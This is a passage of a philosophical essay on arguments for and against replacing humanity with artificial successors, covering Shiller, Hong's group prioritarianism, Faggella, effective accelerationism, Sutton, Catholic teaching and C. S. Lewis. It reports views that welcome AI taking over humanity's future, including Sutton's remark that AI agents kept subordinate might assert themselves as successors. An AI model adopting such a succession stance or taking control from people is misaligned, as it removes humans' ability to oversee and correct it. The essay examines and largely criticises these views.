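The argument shows that we have some reason to bring about better lives rather than worse ones, but Shiller gives too little attention to whose lives they are. A town council should not poison the river, whoever will be living there in a hundred years. It doesn't follow that the council should arrange for the townspeople to die out so that a happier population can replace them. Someone who thinks we owe our descendants a good future because they are our descendants can agree with Shiller about the climate but disagree about replacement. He might answer that artificial beings would be our descendants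 too. But on an impartial view, descent shouldn't matter, and we should be just as willing to make room for happier strangers from another planet.

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He grants that they may, but replies that it would be an odd coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some obstacles do improve a life, the designers of humanity's replacements could include those and leave out others, such as cancer.

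Another objection is that people could improve themselves through medicine and genetics. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a good design from scratch than to repair a body that nobody planned. Even perfected humans would need food and farmland to grow it on.

The last is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that humans have been very bad for the variety of everything else. If the human species is worth preserving for its own sake, he says, small communities would be enough. That would leave humanity with a tiny share of the world's resources, which is close to what Shulman and Bostrom propose.

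He admits that a sceptic could reject one of the argument's assumptions because of the conclusion they lead to. She might deny that anyone could build a conscious machine, or know that they had built one. She might say that we owe future generations very little, which he thinks is an extreme view. Or she might say that humans have an irreplaceable value. The only other candidate he mentions for such a value is being a product of nature, and he calls it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue.

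### Ten for one

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, starts instead from the premise that replacing humanity would be wrong, and looks for a theory that implies this while counting only welfare. He thinks other values and other kinds of moral reason may well count against replacement. But he wants people who care only about welfare to oppose it too, and he finds that almost none of their theories imply that it is wrong.

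He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. He then defines a principle, Beneficent Replacement, under which replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes the world better. If so, the best world is one in which every human has been replaced.

A world of 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1, shows how common theories lead to the principle:

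| Theory | 100 humans | After one exchange | After 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 1 | about 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (sum of square roots) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits that go to the worse off, but their view can still favor replacing humans with artificial beings. One way to apply this weighting is to count the square root of each individual's welfare, so that a being with a welfare of 100 counts for 10 and a human with a welfare of 1 counts for 1. Humans have priority while both exist. But replacing one human with ten of these beings removes a contribution of 1 and adds ten contributions of 10, and the worse-off human no longer exists to have priority. Even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, the ten beings together would contribute more than the one human.

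Hong finds one family of theories that avoids the principle. On a strong "person-affecting" view, one world is better than another only if it is better for somebody who lives in it. The new beings would not have been worse off if they had never existed, so replacing a human with them is no improvement. But the replacement isn't worse overall either, because the two worlds can't be compared. Hong wants a theory on which losing humanity would make things worse.

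### A share for humanity

Hong's theory gives priority to worse-off groups, not to worse-off individuals, so it can favour a comfortable member of a poor group over a needier member of a rich one. Suppose developers can build a shopping mall where the last polar bears live. A nature reserve would give 100 bears five units of welfare each a year, and the mall would give 1,000 people one unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would choose the reserve. They might say they value biodiversity. Hong thinks they could also be concerned for the polar bears as a group, which has so much less than humans.

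To see what humans would receive, let x be their percentage of all resources and y the percentage for artificial beings, who get a thousand times as much welfare out of each unit. Hong takes the square root of each group's total welfare and adds the two together. The best division is the one that maximises

√(1000y) + √x, where x + y = 100.

Because the square-root curve is steep near zero, the first resources that go to humans raise the sum a lot, and later ones raise it less. The sum is largest when moving a little more from one group to the other no longer raises it. That happens when y = 1000x, so x is 100/1001, and humans get about 0.1% of everything. If artificial beings were ten thousand times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

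The formula only weakly supports even this small share. The sum is 316.39 at the best division and 316.23 if artificial beings have everything, so a future without humans scores only about one part in two thousand worse.

With a logarithm in place of the square root, humans get half. The logarithm of 1000y is the logarithm of 1000 plus the logarithm of y, so the artificial beings' efficiency adds the same constant however the universe is divided. The best split would still be 50/50 if they were a million times as efficient. The choice of curve therefore determines whether humans get a thousandth of the universe or half of it, and the idea of priority for worse-off groups doesn't settle that choice. Hong says he used the square root because it is simple.

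The choice of groups matters as much. Humanity loses out both if everyone is a group of one, which turns the theory back into ordinary prioritarianism, and if all conscious beings form a single group, which turns it into something like utilitarianism. With the logarithm, each group gets an equal share, so if the artificial beings formed nine relevant groups, humans would get a tenth instead of half. Hong suggests a grouping is relevant if it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as race or sex sometimes does and the first letter of a surname does not. But he says no theory of groups can be independent of our judgements about who should get what. Someone who doubts that humans should get anything could then also doubt that they are a relevant group.

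Hong acknowledges several problems with his theory. Without a further restriction, people could improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people and so making them a separate group, since two groups with nearly 500 units of welfare each score higher than one group with 1,000. He prevents this by holding that we can't compare worlds that contain different groups, but then creating a group by oppression doesn't make the world worse. The theory also makes ancient history relevant to whom we should help now. If Egyptians under the pharaohs were happy enough, one should give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian rather than to an equally happy Egyptian alive today. Hong finds this acceptable because reparations also depend on the past. Finally, a vast group whose lives are barely worth living may have so much total welfare that adding one mediocre life to a small royal family does more good than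 doubling the welfare of everyone in the vast group. He suggests either measuring a group's welfare differently or accepting the result, since "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival".

Nothing in the theory depends on being human, so an artificial being could accept it and set aside the same 0.1% for us, much as people set aside land for bears. The theory gives humanity a claim as one of the less fortunate groups in the universe, which is quite different from what Musk meant by being pro-human.

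### Delay and the survival of the species

Some utilitarians want to slow the development of AI so that it doesn't destroy humanity. They often argue that our descendants might spread through the galaxy and live well for billions of years. Extinction would prevent this, while a delay of a few decades would only postpone it, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay.

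The argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to have a future. But machines that killed or displaced humans might build their own civilisation, with at least as much welfare as ours would have had. To argue for delay in the same way, a utilitarian needs a premise about how good the lives in that civilisation would be. Without it, she seems to be relying on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise.

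It would be terrible for the people alive at the time if machines killed them. But delaying AI could also harm people alive now, if AI would speed up medicine. More than sixty million people die every year. If AI would have saved all of them, over 600 million people would die because of a ten-year delay. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save about 80 million lives on average, out of some eight billion. This comparison depends heavily on how much AI would do for medicine. If AI prevented only one death in ten during those years, the delay would be worth it.

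A utilitarian can supply the missing premise by arguing that the machines would feel nothing, or that pursuing their goals would produce little happiness or a great deal of suffering. Nobody knows whether she is right, and machines might also be kinder and happier than we are, but that uncertainty is no reason to treat the two futures as equally good. We know that human lives contain happiness and misery, but we don't know whether machines would feel either.

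### Doubt about who is conscious

Many philosophers think that only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake. If they are right, replacing humanity with machines that were not conscious would destroy human welfare and put nothing in its place, even if the machines said they were happy. Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness a very reasonable ground for rejecting his argument. But he thinks it is a risky one for anyone who strongly dislikes the conclusion, because a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt without weakening the moral argument.

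Doubt also makes less difference than one might expect to someone who maximises expected welfare. If machines would be a thousand times as efficient as humans, a 1% chance that they are conscious still makes them ten times as efficient on average. She would give them everything unless the chance was below one in a thousand. Hong sets this doubt aside, but one can add it to his square-root formula by multiplying the machines' term by the probability that they are conscious. The human share then depends heavily on the doubt:

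| Probability that the machines are conscious | Human share, maximising expected total welfare | Human share, square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 1% | 0% | 91% |

At a probability of 1%, a person who maximises expected total welfare accepts a 99% chance that the universe will contain no welfare at all. Many people would consider that a good reason not to decide this way.

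The same arithmetic applies to animals that already exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that there are about ten billion billion insects. If an insect has even a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, then insects together count over a thousand times as much as humanity. They also describe an argument that doesn't depend on adding up pleasures. Many philosophers think that any being that can deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and it isn't unreasonable to predict that AI will soon be able to.

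Caution doesn't always settle how to treat a being that might be conscious. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher whose book Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, argues that people tend to do terrible harm when they wrongly deny that a creature can feel, and usually less harm when they wrongly assume that it can. That is a good reason to stun a lobster before boiling it. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. If each ant counted for a millionth of a human, the colony would count for ten people. It could be called cautious to save the neighbour, whose capacity to suffer nobody doubts, or to save the ants in case they suffer too. When sparing a creature that may feel nothing means letting a person die, overestimating what it feels is no longer the less harmful mistake.

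One could avoid these results by holding that humans are above a threshold of moral importance that no insect reaches. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to then deny that there is a higher threshold a more sophisticated mind could cross. They say that if certain widely held principles are true, humans deserve a much lower priority than they now have. They leave open whether to accept this or reject the principles, so they don't conclude that people should sacrifice humanity to insects or machines.

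Replacing humanity, unlike the choice in the trolley case, can also be postponed. If people keep humanity going and later learn that machines are conscious, they can still make room for them. But if they let humanity die out and the machines turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. If the future is very long, a delay of a few centuries matters little, so even a convinced utilitarian has reason to wait. She would lose that reason once she was sure that the machines were conscious and happier than we are.

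## Loyalty to a purpose of the universe

A utilitarian who learned that machines feel nothing would lose interest in letting them replace people. A woman who leaves her money to seed lifeless planets with microbes doesn't mind that microbes feel nothing, because she thinks the universe ought to fill up with life. She can be loyal to humanity as long as humans help with that, but if something else did it better, she would have no further reason to prefer humans.

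People who say the purpose of the universe is to be filled with life may mean different things. They might believe that someone made the universe for that purpose. They might believe that nobody made it for anything, but that its own laws push it towards life. Or they might think that it isn't heading anywhere, but that a living universe would still be worth bringing about.

### Made for an end, tending to one, or steered

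Someone arguing for loyalty to a purpose of the universe would need to show that the universe had a maker, what the maker wanted, and why the rest of us should want it too. In his essay *The Absurd* (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines learning that other creatures have bred us for food. We would then know our purpose, but nobody would find their life more meaningful because of it. A maker's purpose has a claim on us only if it is a good one, or perhaps if we owe the maker something.

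The British philosopher Philip Goff, in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), argues that physics gives some evidence that the universe has a purpose. When hydrogen fuses into helium, about 0.7% of its mass turns into energy, and the figure depends on the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. At 0.6%, the universe would contain almost nothing but hydrogen. At 0.8%, nearly all the hydrogen would have fused soon after the Big Bang, and there would be no water. Several other constants also have to fall within a narrow range for life to exist. Goff thinks this is too much of a coincidence, and that the constants probably have these values because they allow good things to exist. Because of the suffering in the world, he doesn't believe in an all-powerful and perfectly good God. Instead, he considers a designer with limited powers, laws of nature with goals built into them,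 and a conscious universe.

Many physicists prefer to suppose that there are a great many universes with different constants, and that living things naturally find themselves in one that permits life. Goff compares this to seeing a gambler on an astonishing run of luck and concluding that the casino must be full of other gamblers, even though their presence would not have improved this one's chances. But we could not have observed a universe that didn't permit life, and philosophers still disagree about how much difference that makes. Even if Goff is right, his evidence is very little help in working out what the purpose is, because constants that allow water and long-lived stars allow humans, whales and perhaps thinking machines without favouring any of them.

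Nagel, who is an atheist, defends a purpose without a maker in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He doubts that chance and the known laws of physics made it at all likely that matter would produce beings who are conscious, can reason and can recognise what is good. He suggests there might be further laws that make steps towards life and mind more probable than physics alone would. Our lives would then be part of "the universe gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself". He offers this as a possibility, not a worked-out theory. To confirm it, someone would have to show that life and mind arise more often than ordinary chemistry and natural selection would lead us to expect, and nobody knows how often that is.

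The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was more confident. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter keeps forming more complex wholes, and that more complex creatures are more conscious. He thought humans had covered the planet with a layer of thought, which he expected to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point. He identified this point with Christ, but thought a scientist could see the direction of this process without sharing his faith.

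The fossil record doesn't support him very well. Bacteria have flourished for over three billion years without becoming much more complex, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread towards greater complexity. Some of its descendants would have become complex even if each step had been as likely to make them simpler.

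Teilhard thought that people united at the Omega Point would become more fully themselves, as people sometimes do in a good marriage, rather than lose their individuality. In the religion and science journal Zygon (2025), Louis Caruana extends some of Teilhard's views to a "future togetherness" of all living things.

Someone who only thinks that an outcome is worth steering towards can ignore these disputes about physics and fossils. She has to show that the outcome is good enough to justify the sacrifices it requires. She can't appeal to the universe for support, but people who start with this modest claim often go on to talk as if they could.

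### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella mostly makes the modest claim. The Center for Genetics and Society republished an excerpt from WIRED's report on a symposium he held in San Francisco in June 2025. In it, he says the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a worthy successor, an intelligence with enough power and wisdom that you would "gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, decide where life goes from here. In his invitation, he wrote that the event was not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

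According to WIRED, Faggella thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and autopoietic, by which he means able to keep developing and generating new kinds of experience. He believes most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. He calls what should grow *potentia*, a term he takes from Spinoza and uses for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going, from claws and wings to language.

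Faggella agrees with utilitarians that consciousness matters, since a galaxy of brilliant machines with no inner life would fail this test. But a galaxy of contented minds that never changed would also fail it, as, presumably, would a humanity that stayed comfortably as it is. Vox reports that at a later symposium in New York, he told his audience they could tie all their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

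Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is odd for someone who thinks humanity shouldn't be the measure of value, because it depends on what "you", presumably a human being, would gladly prefer. If none of his readers would ever prefer a machine to determine the future, no machine could be worthy by this definition. Faggella might answer that he means a well-informed person who has thought about it properly. That is reasonable, but then that person's preference is only a sign that the successor is worthy, and his case rests on the two traits.

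A new intelligence could determine the future without being the only one left in it, just as a king can abdicate and live quietly in the country for another thirty years. Humans may have other pleasant ways to give up control. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella and the interviewer Koetsier discuss the possibility of posthuman bliss in advanced simulations. But humans, like the king, would need a successor who left them alone. If the new intelligence decided to end humanity, someone who had gladly preferred its judgement to ours would have little basis for objecting.

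A milder version comes from Brian Thomas Swimme, a guest on Faggella's podcast. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, Faggella introduces him as a cosmologist who sees humanity as an expression of a much larger creative process, not as the centre of value. Swimme asks how people might take part in that process wisely. A person can take part in something larger than herself without handing it over to anyone, as a musician does in an orchestra that will outlast her.

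### Following the universe

Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, especially AI. Writing as Beff Jezos, he set out its principles with a co-author known as bayeslord in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's argument that matter driven by a source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder).

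Jezos and bayeslord argue that life captures energy, that intelligence helps it capture more, and that capitalism, which they call a form of intelligence, directs energy to whatever makes civilisation grow. They therefore want people to follow "the will of the universe" and help this process along. They object to heavy regulation because it reduces variety, citing the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster where fitness varies more.

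The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, its probability compares with that of the same process running backwards as

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

When σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For a cup of tea σ is vastly larger, so milk spreads through the tea and never separates out again. But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse, so it can't be used to compare a future full of computers with one full of meadows. England's work does compare different outcomes, but the energy each one uses up is only one of several things that affect how likely it is. Another is how easily the system can get there from where it started.

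The two authors also change what the universe is supposed to favour. At first it is matter that converts free energy to entropy, and later it is civilisations that convert free energy to "utility". If the aim is entropy, human activity adds very little, since the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as all human industry uses, and does so without any intelligence. An aim of utility requires someone to say what the energy should be useful for, which can't be derived from thermodynamics.

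Verdon's hope could come true in a universe without consciousness, but he doesn't expect that to happen. He and bayeslord suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough, and that "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, would lose out to conscious ones. Perhaps they would, but plenty of machines already beat people at tasks like chess, and no one supposes they win because they feel something.

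Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, writes in *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, that people can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". In that case, he says, they should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

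He gave his reasons for thinking it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. No government or organisation can speak for all of humanity and decide how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI, or to humans who have augmented themselves with it.

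The last step is the weakest, since clever people don't reliably end up in charge, although they might if the gap in intelligence were large enough. More importantly, the argument is only a prediction, so it could persuade someone who dreads the outcome as easily as someone who looks forward to it.

Another of Sutton's ideas explains his pride better. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of the interview, quotes him calling the arrival of AI "a major stage in the universe", the transition from replicators to design. Plants, animals and people make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers who understand an intelligence can change it deliberately and much faster. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he also told an audience at Upper Bound, an AI conference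 in Edmonton, that AI isn't alien to us, because philosophers have tried to understand the human mind for thousands of years and AI continues their work. That is a reason for people to be proud of AI as a human achievement, and it would be just as good if the universe had no direction.

### Who would accept the end of humanity

These people differ a good deal on whether they would be content to see humanity die out. A researcher from a major AI company came closest to saying he would be. Over drinks after the New York symposium, he told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if humans didn't survive at all, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A biologist at the same table wanted people to merge with AI, and expected that only a select group would make it through.

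Sutton seems willing to accept that humans might disappear, though he doesn't call for it. In a 2023 talk on AI succession, he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thinks that intelligent machines could displace us from existence and that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. In another talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton advised against resisting the rise of AI but also urged collaboration towards an inclusive future. He warned that AI agents kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

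Faggella appears to think that humanity may well end whether or not anyone accepts it. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his remark that people at the big laboratories "know that AGI is likely to end humanity" but have incentives not to discuss it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) WIRED reports that he also called the current race to build it reckless. Someone who expects humanity to end can reasonably care about what succeeds it, and that doesn't prove he wants humanity to end. But Faggella also told the New York audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, so his interest in the successor isn't only a precaution.

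Verdon is harder to interpret, and readers commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* disagree about whether his view implies human extinction. He and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They contrast this with transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and compare transhumanists' attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. None of this is a call to get rid of anyone, but humans would have little reason to entrust their defence to someone with no particular allegiance to their biological form.

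Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella, the host of the New York symposium, who called him brave for coming. Carson told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

### A purpose that includes people

Pope Leo XIV also believes that the universe has a purpose, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Vox quotes, he warns that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity in the age of AI, and writes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Musk said only that he was on humanity's side, which leaves others free to take another side. In Leo's view, someone who gladly gave up her humanity would be doing something wrong.

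In Catholic teaching, God made human beings in his own image. The Second Vatican Council added in *Gaudium et spes* (1965) that they are the only creatures on earth that God wanted for their own sake. If that is true, nobody can serve God's purpose by getting rid of people, because those people are part of what God wants. God's wanting someone doesn't depend on their intelligence, so the teaching also covers newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, who are difficult cases for personists.

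A critic might say that this makes loyalty to humans derivative, since it values them because God does. In one way it does. A man may start to look after his stepdaughter because his wife loves her, and at that stage his care would end if the marriage did. But his wife loves the girl herself, and anyone who really shares her love will come to do the same. A Catholic can say that God likewise loves humans themselves, so anyone who really shares his love will come to love them that way too, and can add that the believer's bond with God will not end.

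A post on CASTAC, a blog by anthropologists who study science and technology, objects that this general kind of spiritual humanism puts humans back at the centre of everything by describing a universe aimed at human flourishing. Its questions are "Why human flourishing?" and "Who said?" Leo can answer the second, though the answer will convince only people who believe in God. Verdon has no comparable answer, because a physical tendency cannot declare a purpose.

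Vox's reporter objects instead that humans have never stayed the same. Farming changed our diet, which changed the shape of our jaws, and appealing to fixed human traits doesn't help anyone decide which changes to accept next. But a Catholic need not believe that God's image depends on the shape of our jaws. She would have more trouble with changes to memory or the capacity for love, and she would have to argue about them case by case like everyone else.

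The reporter also recalls an old Jewish teaching that each of us should carry a slip of paper in each pocket, one with the words "I am but dust and ashes" and the other with the message that the world was created for me. Faggella's talk of the cosmos gives people only the first message, that they are insignificant.

### Why a tendency is not yet a good

A reader who commented on Jezos and bayeslord's text imagines a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer, but instead tells her it is "the will of the universe" for the cancer to consume her, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He then spends the visit telling her a great deal about nitrogen in the soil. Nobody would be persuaded, even though his chemistry is correct.

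T. H. Huxley, the biologist best known for defending Darwin, made this objection in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. People had begun to argue that since humans had evolved through ruthless competition, they should go on competing ruthlessly. Huxley thought the word "fittest" had misled them, because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be only lichens and microscopic algae. He added that our immoral feelings evolved just as our moral ones did, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He compared civilisation to a garden, which survives only because someone keeps weeding it.

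The objection creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to serve the universe's purpose. If she thinks the purpose is worthy because the universe aims at it, she would have to serve lichens if the universe aimed at lichens. If she thinks it is worthy for another reason, perhaps because conscious minds are good, she could give that reason without appealing to the universe.

She could reply that the universe's direction is evidence of what is good. Nagel suggests that life may exist because it is necessary for value, and if things did come about because they were good, we could learn something about what is good from where they were heading. We accept a good doctor's prescription as evidence in a similar way, but we trust the doctor because we have some independent way of knowing that she cures people. The universe produces minds, but also parasitic wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and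 on present evidence it is heading in the very long run towards darkness and cold. Someone who picks minds from this list and says that they are what the universe is for has already decided that minds are better than the other things on it.

Knowing that the universe has a tendency could still be useful. Goff thinks a cosmic purpose would give people reason to hope, since their small efforts might be contributing to something larger. Knowing the tendency may also help people judge which goals are easy to reach and which are hopeless, but not which goals to want. And if the outcome will come about whatever people do, as Sutton's word "inevitable" suggests, it is unclear why anyone should urge them to work for it. Jezos and bayeslord can answer that it would be better to reach it sooner. But we don't usually treat the inevitability of death as a reason to hasten it, and reaching any inevitable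 outcome sooner is better only if the outcome is good.

Believers in a maker have the best reply. Suppose a woman inherits an orchard that her grandmother planted and hoped the family would keep. If the trees had simply grown there, she might sell it, but her grandmother's hope gives her some reason not to. The same hope about a gallows would give her no reason to keep it, so the purpose has to be decent. A decent purpose can therefore matter more because someone we love or owe something to has it. Leo can make this argument about God, but Verdon can't make it about thermodynamics. Faggella doesn't need it as long as he claims only that the successor he describes would be worth having.

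### An end pushed to its limit

Even if we set aside whether the universe has a purpose, someone still has to say which outcome is worth steering it towards. People who work in computing and physics often choose a measurable quantity such as complexity. They point out that brains, rainforests and symphonies are all complex.

By one standard measure, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros are very simple, because a short program can print them. A million random digits are about as complex as a string of that length can be, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the digits themselves. By this measure, the static on an untuned television is more complex than any film. Maximizing entropy is no better a goal, since the universe will have the most entropy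 when everything has spread out into a thin, even gas. Minimizing entropy would lead to a perfect crystal at absolute zero, in which nothing ever happens.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a more sophisticated measure called logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. The zeros and the static are both shallow, because a computer can print either of them quickly. Living things are probably deep, since they took evolution so long to produce, but the result of a century of pointless arithmetic is also deep if there is no quicker way to get it. A universe that maximised depth might therefore consist of computers doing enormous calculations that are of no use to anyone.

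"Intelligence" seems to be an exception, but perhaps only because nobody has defined it precisely enough for us to see what its maximum looks like. The same may be true of *potentia*. A skilled lock-picker has more powers than a mediocre one, as does a virus that can infect every species compared with one that infects only pigs.

This argument can be used against humanists as well as people who care about the cosmos. A humanist who wanted as much human happiness as possible could end up with billions of people on a perfect drug. The trouble comes from trying to maximise one quantity, and sensible people of every view can value something without doing that. One commenter in the discussion of Verdon's views, for example, thinks it would be "cool" for civilisation to capture as much energy as it can, but doesn't regard that as the greatest good.

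A better reply is that the end is a process rather than a quantity. A good conversation doesn't aim at the largest possible number of words, and it would be strange to ask what a maximum conversation is like. Faggella's demand that a successor be autopoietic can be read as a wish to preserve a process in which living things keep discovering new ways to live. Neither the crystal nor the gas could contain such a process. Swimme's universe of "continual becoming" is also a process.

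This rules out the crystal, but plenty of bad processes also keep producing new things. Influenza produces new strains every year, and two countries in an arms race keep inventing new weapons. If the process is worth continuing only when the new things are good, we need to know what makes them good, and calling the purpose a process doesn't explain that.

A defender could add conditions about how the process treats those who take part in it, just as we value a fair election partly for how it reaches its result, whoever wins. She might say that life should go on becoming richer and more varied in ways that respect the individuals already living, and that nobody should fix the outcome in advance. A reader might find this much the most attractive version of the idea, and the hardest to reduce to absurdity. But it gives hardly any support to replacing humanity. Humans are among those individuals,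 so a process that got rid of them in favor of better participants would violate its own conditions. Even Verdon's argument from variety seems to count against getting rid of us, since a universe with both machines and humans is more varied than one with machines alone.

### Weston and what he loves

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, gave two of these loyalties to one character. In *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), the physicist Weston travels to Mars so that humans can settle there and later move on to other worlds as planets and suns die. He is ready to kill the intelligent beings who live on Mars. He has kidnapped a man named Ransom to hand over to them because he believes they want a human sacrifice.

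The ruler of Mars, a spirit called the Oyarsa, questions Weston about what he loves and concludes that "what you really love is no completed creature but the very seed itself". The Oyarsa reasons that if Weston loved the human mind, he would care about the Martians, whose minds are as good as his. Weston doesn't love the human body either, since he admits that his descendants on other worlds will have to change their shape. And he clearly doesn't love any particular person, because he was willing to let Ransom die.

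In *Perelandra* (1943), Weston arrives on Venus and says he no longer cares about humanity as such. He now believes that a life-force is driving the universe upwards towards Spirit and has chosen him as its instrument. When Ransom questions him, Weston says he would murder Ransom, betray England to the Germans or publish lies as serious research if the life-force prompted him to.

Lewis made his argument easier by inventing a man who is vain and cruel as well as mistaken. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane complained in a review that Lewis had been unfair to scientists. In a reply unpublished in his lifetime, Lewis said his target was the belief that our species must survive even if it has to give up pity, happiness and freedom to do so. Few people hold that belief without qualification. Still, the Oyarsa's questions are good, and they are hard for some defenders of humanity to answer, as well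 as for its would-be successors.

Weston's first loyalty sounds like Musk's, but a person can be pro-human without resembling Weston. The fire brigade that goes into a home for people with dementia would easily pass the Oyarsa's test, because it is trying to save the particular people inside. Weston is devoted to a line of descent, and he would be satisfied even if it led to creatures he had nothing in common with. Someone who wants humans on Mars has to ask whether she cares about the people who would go there or only about having humans there.

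Sutton and Faggella could say that they do love someone, namely the minds that will come after us. In Patel's interview, Sutton suggests that people may choose to regard AI as their offspring and be proud of it. A couple can love a child they haven't yet conceived, but we would doubt that love if they neglected their two existing children while decorating a room for the third. Humans alive now are in the position of those two children, and so are any conscious machines that people build along the way and then discard for better ones.

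A purpose for the universe can be worth something even if caring about it isn't a way of loving anyone. A woman who hopes that paintings will last in a sealed cave isn't loving anybody by hoping it, and she does no harm. She would do harm if miners were trapped in the cave and she refused to let rescuers drill through the painted wall. Weston would refuse for the sake of either of his two causes, and in both novels Ransom is in the miners' position.

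## Whether anything can matter apart from a point of view

People who propose a goal for the universe usually think it would be worth reaching even if nobody preferred it. Utilitarians similarly think a caged hen's suffering would be bad even if no human minded. Williams denied that there is any scale of importance beyond the concerns of those who do the valuing. If he was right, people who put humans first aren't misreading such a scale, but they can't claim its support either. People who would rather see machines inherit the Earth could defend their preference in the same way.

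### A test that doesn't exist

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams traces the idea of cosmic importance to a time when nearly everyone in Europe believed in God. Some Renaissance writers, following Petrarch, celebrated human beings as the finest thing in creation, while Martin Luther thought humans were hideously fallen. Both sides assumed that the state of humanity mattered enormously to the universe, because it mattered to God.

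Others concluded from the size of the universe that humanity hardly mattered. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about how small the Earth is in the vastness of space. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends. Williams thinks Russell was confused. If there is no test of cosmic importance, humanity can't have failed it, just as someone who never entered a piano competition can't have lost. Human activities can be important or unimportant only from our own point of view, at least until we meet other beings whose opinion of us we could respect.

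Williams suspects that critics of speciesism still believe in the old scale and have only put something new at the top. He compares them with Luther, who also thought that selfishness had twisted human beings. But Luther thought people could not save themselves, while the critics hope that reason and a good theory will save them. Williams warns that anyone who tries to justify every human trait to a higher authority will end up either deceiving herself or hating humanity. Pugh and colleagues reply that wanting to improve human nature need not mean hating it, which seems right, since people who try to improve their bodies don't usually hate them.

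### The observer who takes on every pain

Many utilitarians would say that they can explain impartiality without a cosmic scale of value, by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and favours nobody. People already care about suffering, but they care more when it is close to home or when the sufferer is human. An ideal observer would care about all suffering equally, so we can correct our bias by asking what she would want.

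Williams objects that knowing what the observer would want doesn't tell us what to do. Much of the suffering the observer sees happens when animals eat one another, so perhaps humans should be policing nature. Utilitarians usually answer that this would be a poor use of our time. Williams finds this answer unconvincing and thinks that utilitarians, like everyone else, really feel the idea is crazy. McMahan doesn't think it is crazy. In a newspaper article that Grau quotes, McMahan is inclined to conclude that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out.

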